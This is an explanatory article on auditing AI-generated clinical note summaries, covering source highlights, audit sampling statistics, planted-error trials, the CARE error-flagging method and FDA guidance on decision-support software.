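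Suppose clinicians catch 30% of the errors in a summary without links to the source, but only 20% when links are present and they don't open them. If opening the source raises the catch rate to 80% for one kind of error, clinicians will catch more of those errors with links than without once they open more than one link in six. For wrong abbreviation expansions, opening the source might raise the catch rate to only 35%, and clinicians would have to open two thirds of the links just to do as well as they would without any. These percentages are invented, but they show how the same links could help clinicians catch more of one kind of error and fewer of another.

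Data on how often people check citations are scarce. Ding and colleagues recorded a check for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. These figures overstate how often people checked the sources themselves, because a "check" meant hovering over the citation's number to see the web address, not opening the page and reading it.

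Physicians with access to a patient's record probably check more, since those in Verma and colleagues' trial opened it for about 30% of questions. Counting edits is a worse way to measure checking than counting opened links. In the paediatric trial, clinicians changed 83% of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place.

Chanda and colleagues' results further complicate the reply, because their physicians had to judge every source before they could continue. They may not have read each source carefully, but unopened links can't explain why they abandoned 15 correct answers. Opening sources more often would help when the "no" in a CT report has been lost, but much less when the source looks right.

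Telling clinicians where a tool tends to fail may work better than asking them to be more careful. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study that compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI system performs. Information about its performance on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, whereas stating its overall accuracy did not. A highlighter might similarly show, beside "multiple sclerosis", that the model had expanded "MS" wrongly in three of 20 previously checked summaries. Unlike a darker highlight, this would give the clinician a reason to keep reading until sentence 4.

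## Using highlights in an audit

A hospital audits the software to find out how often its summaries are wrong and how many of the errors clinicians miss, whereas a clinician checking a summary before signing it needs to know whether it is right about one patient.

The clinician usually has only a few minutes, and a highlight saves searching for the source. Those minutes are best spent on statements that would do the most harm if wrong, such as diagnoses, doses and anything containing "no". In the invented note, the clinician should check "multiple sclerosis" before "Discharged home", and read beyond the highlighted "PMH: MS, AF" for anything that contradicts that diagnosis. The clinician should also read the unhighlighted sentences, which include the warfarin plan. This check hardly depends on whether the highlight is faithful.

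An auditor can use highlights in the same way, but also has to audit the highlights, because they may point to the wrong sentence or make a wrong statement look right. Faithfulness matters more in an audit because it helps predict future errors, such as the stock phrase "Discharged home" appearing in the summary of a patient who went somewhere else.

### The audit step by step

1. Save the note as it stood, the unedited draft, the final text, the highlights and the model version.
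2. Choose summaries at random.
3. Check every statement in each draft against the whole note.
4. Read the unhighlighted text for omissions.
5. Run deletion tests on a subsample of statements.
6. Compare each draft with the final text.

The software should save the highlights when it creates them, because they may be impossible to recreate later. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran into this problem with a system that flags likely errors in summaries. After they updated it, they could no longer reproduce the flags that clinicians had seen in their study, and had to rely on the study's logs.

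Duke's Scout keeps a suitable record. Yeh and colleagues describe each task as a logged event with one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations. The team that runs a tool shouldn't hold the only evidence of its errors. Duke's security reviewers wanted logs that someone else could verify, so the Scout team now sends prompts and responses to a separate hospital log system.

Random sampling matters because a tool's own warnings miss many errors. In the earlier ClinTrace example, the 20% of sentences with the lowest groundedness scores contained only 43% of the faulty sentences. An auditor who checked only that 20% would overestimate the error rate and miss the faulty sentences with higher scores. A hospital can add summaries for high-risk patients, such as those on warfarin, to the sample as long as it reports their results separately.

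Two clinicians should check each statement independently, with the highlights hidden at least some of the time so that a convincing highlight doesn't mislead the auditors too. Clinicians can disagree substantially about errors. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians label the same 228 summary sentences about hospital stays. One marked 12 as unsupported and the other marked six, but they agreed on only four. With a single reviewer, the hospital would have reported an error rate of either 5.3% or 2.6%, depending on the reviewer.

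Unhighlighted text is a good place to start looking for omissions, but a summary can also leave out facts from highlighted sentences. If the summary said only "Warfarin held", a highlighter would colour all of sentence 5, including the instruction to restart the drug. The auditor has to check whether the summary includes every important fact in each highlighted sentence.

The deletion tests show whether the hospital can say that its highlights mark what the model relied on. They should cover a random sample of correct statements as well as the wrong ones, and remove every copy of a fact at once. They also require the model version that wrote the summary, which a vendor may have withdrawn by the time of the audit.

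Comparing drafts with final texts shows which errors clinicians corrected, missed or introduced. The paediatric trial used this comparison to find that most wrong abbreviation expansions survived editing. If the software also logs clicks, the auditor can see whether the clinician opened the highlight beside each surviving error. If most clinicians never opened it, the hospital could change the screen or the training. If they opened it and still missed the error, the highlight isn't much help with that kind of error.

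### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditors check 100 statements and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

A true error rate of about 3% is therefore still plausible. At that rate, a summary with 20 statements would have a 46% chance of containing at least one error. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of statements checked.

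| Statements checked without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 187 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row matches the manual review of Scout, which found no fabricated content in 187 claims, though some were unsupported. But those claims came from only five outputs. If fabrications tend to occur together in a few bad outputs, the number of outputs matters more than the number of claims. Five clean outputs are compatible with a fabrication in as many as 45% of all outputs, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. An audit should therefore report both how many statements it checked and how many summaries they came from, since 100 statements from 20 summaries are better evidence than 100 from five.

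### Testing with planted errors

Suppose a hospital plants errors in summaries to test its highlights. Clinicians catch 50% of them without highlights, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. The number of errors needed in each arm of the trial is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. With 0.50 and 0.65, the result is 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225 ≈ 166, and a slightly more exact formula gives 170. Smaller improvements need much larger trials: a rise to 60% would take about 385 errors per arm.

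These figures assume that every error is an independent test, which isn't true when each clinician reviews many of them. A careful reader will catch most of the errors and a hurried one will miss most. If each clinician reviews m errors, the hospital has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same clinician. With ten errors each and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each arm needs about 320 errors and 32 clinicians.

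The correlation could easily be higher. Without assistance, the three clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. Three people are too few for a reliable estimate, but differences that large would imply a ρ of about 0.3. Each arm would then need about 630 errors. The trial is more efficient if every clinician works both with and without highlights, because each person's general carefulness affects both arms equally.

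The best errors to plant are real ones from the hospital's own audit, shown with their original highlights. If researchers invent an error instead, they can feed the altered summary through the model and collect its attention weights, but the model might have attended to different sentences if it had made the mistake itself. The trial should use copies of records, never live ones. It should also include enough errors of each kind, since an average could hide that highlights help with lost negations but not with wrong expansions.

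### Flagging likely errors instead of showing sources

Bedi and colleagues designed CARE to flag sentences in the summary that may be unsupported and sentences in the note that the summary may have wrongly omitted, which is a different purpose from a highlighter's. The hospital chooses the acceptable risk of missed errors, α (alpha), which was 15% in the main tests.

CARE asks a language model, GPT-5-mini, whether the note supports each summary sentence. It also asks whether each note sentence is important and whether the summary covers it. The model judges each sentence five times, and CARE scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages the five scores. CARE decides which scores should trigger a flag using a set of documents in which GPT-5, a stronger model, has labelled the errors. The part that sets each kind of flag is called a controller.

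The hallucination controller flags a summary sentence if its support score is at or below a threshold. A higher threshold flags more sentences and misses fewer errors. CARE chooses the lowest one for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled documents and k is the number with at least one unsupported sentence that CARE didn't flag. With 99 documents and an α of 15%, k can be at most 14. If new documents resemble the labelled ones, the average chance that one contains an unflagged unsupported sentence is then no more than 15%.

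The omission controller flags a note sentence only if its importance and non-coverage (1 minus the coverage score) both meet their thresholds. It limits the average share of a note's omissions that go unflagged. CARE has to set the two thresholds together, because a sentence that passes one can fail the other. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added a coverage threshold, the share of omissions missed was 19% to 50%, depending on the dataset.

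To avoid this, CARE orders 441 pairs of thresholds from the most permissive to the strictest. It tests them in turn and stops when it can't show with 95% confidence that a pair keeps the missed share within α. It then uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. As in an audit, a small sample can't prove much. Even with no missed omissions, 0.85ⁿ falls below 0.05 only when n reaches 19, so CARE needs at least 19 labelled documents.

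In the invented note, CARE should flag the warfarin plan, which is important and missing from the summary. It should also flag "multiple sclerosis" if GPT-5-mini takes the echo result into account. If GPT-5-mini also expands "MS" wrongly, the support score will be high and CARE won't flag the error.

### When most of the note is coloured

On hospital-course notes from MIMIC-IV, the hallucination controller flagged 13.5% of summary sentences and caught 86% of the unsupported ones. The omission controller caught 89.5% of omissions but flagged 62% of the note. It can flag a sentence when just one of the five answers is "partially covered", so the summary already covers many of the flagged sentences.

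Colouring 62% of a note doesn't draw attention to anything in particular, but the colour still carries some information. In the sample that clinicians checked, about 15% of note sentences were omissions, so a typical note of 115 sentences would have about 18. CARE would flag 71 sentences containing 16 of them, while 71 random sentences would contain 11. The 44 unflagged sentences would contain only two, so dimming those 44 might help a reader more than colouring the other 71.

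Someone who skipped the unflagged sentences would save 38% of the reading but miss at least one omission in 63% of these documents. CARE counts all omissions equally, so the missed one could be the warfarin plan.

Flagging fewer sentences means missing more omissions:

| Rule, on hospital-course notes | Note sentences flagged | Average share of omissions missed |
|---|---|---|
| CARE, with α at 15% | 62% | 10% |
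| Both thresholds fixed at 0.5 | 51% | 19% |
| Thresholds with the best F1 | 26% | 40% |

Part of the problem is that the summaries left out roughly half of the sentences that GPT-5 had labelled important. A better summary would need fewer flags. Removing repetition would also help, since about 19% of the flagged sentences in a set of longer records repeated something CARE had already flagged.

In a small randomized study, three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, completed 75 reviews, 37 of them with CARE's flags. The main measure was the percentage of omissions marked by either the clinician or CARE. It was 50.4% without the flags and 79.0% with them, and the reviews took no longer. By this measure, a tool that coloured the entire note would score 100% even if the clinician ignored it.

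The omissions that clinicians marked themselves are a better measure of whether the flags helped them. These rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The edited summaries don't show a benefit either. According to an automated check, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. Clinicians also corrected unflagged hallucinations about as often as flagged ones (58% and 51%). The study used an earlier version of CARE, so the current version may do better or worse.

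CARE's calibration would also work with other scores, including attention-based ones, but with a weak score, CARE has to flag far more sentences to reach the same level of risk. When Bedi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini's support scores with embedding similarity, CARE had to flag 85% of summary sentences on hospital-course notes instead of 13.5%. They didn't test attention, but ClinTrace's groundedness score barely beat guessing with Qwen3, so CARE would probably have to flag a similar share of sentences if it used that score.

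The promised risk levels also depend on GPT-5's labels being right. Clinicians' labels gave reasonably similar results for hallucinations, with CARE flagging 73 of the 83 sentences they had marked as unsupported. However, most of the documents they labelled came from the calibration set. A hospital could calibrate CARE on its own clinicians' labels, which the audit would already have produced.

### Whether a highlight satisfies US regulators

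The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance, interprets these criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decisions without replacing their judgement. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

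A discharge-note summarizer could plausibly meet the first three criteria, because it works from text and the guidance lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, as an example of decision support. For the review criterion, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, and how they built and validated it. FDA also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient, point out missing or unexpected data, and put the most relevant information first to avoid overload. Highlighting 62% of a note would do little to meet that last recommendation.

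Attention highlights can meet part of this requirement. If a summary only restates the record, a link to the right sentence lets the clinician check the basis of a statement, whether or not the highlight is faithful. But if the software recommended restarting warfarin because of the patient's mitral stenosis, a highlight on the echo result would show only the relevant patient data, and the clinician would also need the guideline or study behind the advice. Highlights also can't show how developers validated the software.

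One of FDA's examples comes close to requiring faithfulness. In it, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the review criterion, partly because clinicians can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A developer who presented attention highlights as those variables would need deletion tests to justify the claim.

FDA says developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. A planted-error trial would be a good test, because clinicians who can review the basis of a summary should notice when the note contradicts it. Highlights can't make software for urgent decisions meet the criterion, since FDA assumes that clinicians won't have time to review anything. FDA hasn't defined which decisions are urgent enough, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software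 Guidance* (2026).

The rules for generative AI remain unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to collect comments before it writes any guidance. The agency proposes to assess risk by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to changes in another company's underlying model. Such changes are also why an audit needs to record the model version.

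MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market currently uses generative AI in a regulated way, so a hospital can't count on FDA having reviewed its summarizer. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers are probably best equipped to run deletion tests, which require access to the model, but they can't find out which errors a hospital's clinicians miss without that hospital's drafts and final texts.
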